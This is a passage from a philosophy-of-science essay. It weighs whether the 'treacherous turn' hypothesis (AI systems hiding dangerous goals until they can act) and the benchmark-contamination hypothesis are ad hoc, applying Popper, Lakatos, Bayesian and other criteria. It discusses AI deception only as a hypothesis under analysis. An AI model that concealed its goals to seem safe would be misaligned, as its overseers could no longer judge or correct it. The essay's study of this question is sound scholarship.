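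Results on a broader measure are harder to interpret. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index of model abilities so that 60 per cent of it depends on private questions or withheld answers. The gap between the best models and the best open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, widened from 3 points to 12. Contamination of the older tests would explain the wider gap if it had helped the open models more, but the company also replaced many of the tasks, which might explain it too. The leading model scored 58 at the time, and in November PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65. Memorised answers are a poor explanation for that gain, because most of the index depends on questions or answers that are not public.

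Defenders of T can continue in two ways. They can broaden A' to say that the models had seen *similar* problems. But the models have read a large part of the internet, so nearly any problem resembles something in their training, and the broad version rules out very little. Or they can say that puzzle games don't measure general reasoning. ARC Prize itself says that a perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, because its games lack the open-ended complexity of the real world. That is a fair point, but a sceptic who had previously accepted such games as a test would be changing what T means. Popper's rule for this case is to examine the theory again as though it were new.

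### The verdicts

In the table, "contamination" means the narrow claim that the models had seen the particular problems or answers.

| Criterion | Treacherous turn, weak | Treacherous turn, strong | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper's independent testability | Not ad hoc | Ad hoc | Not ad hoc |
| Ad hoc₁ (no new predictions) | No | Yes | No |
| Ad hoc₂ (no confirmed predictions) | No, but people dispute the evidence | Yes | No |
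| Ad hoc₃ (outside the plan) | No | Yes, if it requires perfect concealment | No dated plan to judge by |
| Leplin's conditions | Can't be run | Can't be run | Can't be run |
| Schindler's coherence | Depends on the analogy with people | Ad hoc, if it requires perfect concealment | Not ad hoc |
| Scott's test | Ad hoc to accept | Ad hoc to accept | Ad hoc to accept before the audit, but not after |
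| Votsis's measure | Can't be run | Can't be run | Can't be run |
| Smid's definition | Not ad hoc | Not ad hoc | Not ad hoc |
| Bayesian comparison | Moderately ad hoc | Severely or barely, depending on the reason given | Barely, for the public tests |
| Use of the evidence | Not ad hoc | Not ad hoc | Depends on who proposed it |

The two columns for the treacherous turn differ because they cover different versions of the argument. Popper's test, Lakatos's senses of "ad hoc" and Schindler's account treat the versions differently because the strong one drops the predictions or adds flawless concealment. The Bayesian verdict on the strong version also depends on its wording, since "they are hiding it perfectly" and "they are not the kind of AI we mean" have very different prior probabilities, and refuting one does not refute the other.

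The strong version passes Smid's test because it explains why a dangerous AI would seem safe, but fails Popper's because the explanation would fit any behaviour. More evidence couldn't resolve this conflict, because the two tests set different requirements. Nor could it resolve Scott's disagreement with Popper about the weak version, because Popper's test is about whether a hypothesis is worth proposing and testing, while Scott's is about whether anyone should accept it yet.

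The verdicts in the use-of-evidence row also conflict with those in the testability row. Bostrom published the treacherous turn before there was any evidence to explain away, so neither version uses E, but the strong version is still untestable. Contamination has passed several tests, yet a sceptic may well have proposed it only because the scores rose. OpenAI was not trying to save T and began its audit because progress on the benchmark had slowed. If the use-of-evidence criterion gives different verdicts for OpenAI and the sceptic, the difference comes from the criterion, since both propose the same hypothesis.

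The empty verdicts result from missing inputs. Schindler's verdict on the weak version is open for the same reason. An accepted theory of how training gives a system its goals would settle whether the analogy with people holds, but there isn't one yet.

The verdict on the contamination hypothesis also differs from the verdict on T, the theory it protects. Suppose, with invented figures, that T starts with a probability of 0.5, and that high scores on public tests have a probability of 0.7 if T is true, because contamination was likely, and 0.9 if T is false. Those scores lower T's probability only to 0.44. If Astra's score on the unseen games then has a probability of 0.1 if T is true and 0.5 if it is false, T's probability falls to 0.13. The contamination hypothesis is reasonable and largely true, but it can't protect T from a score on problems the models had not seen.
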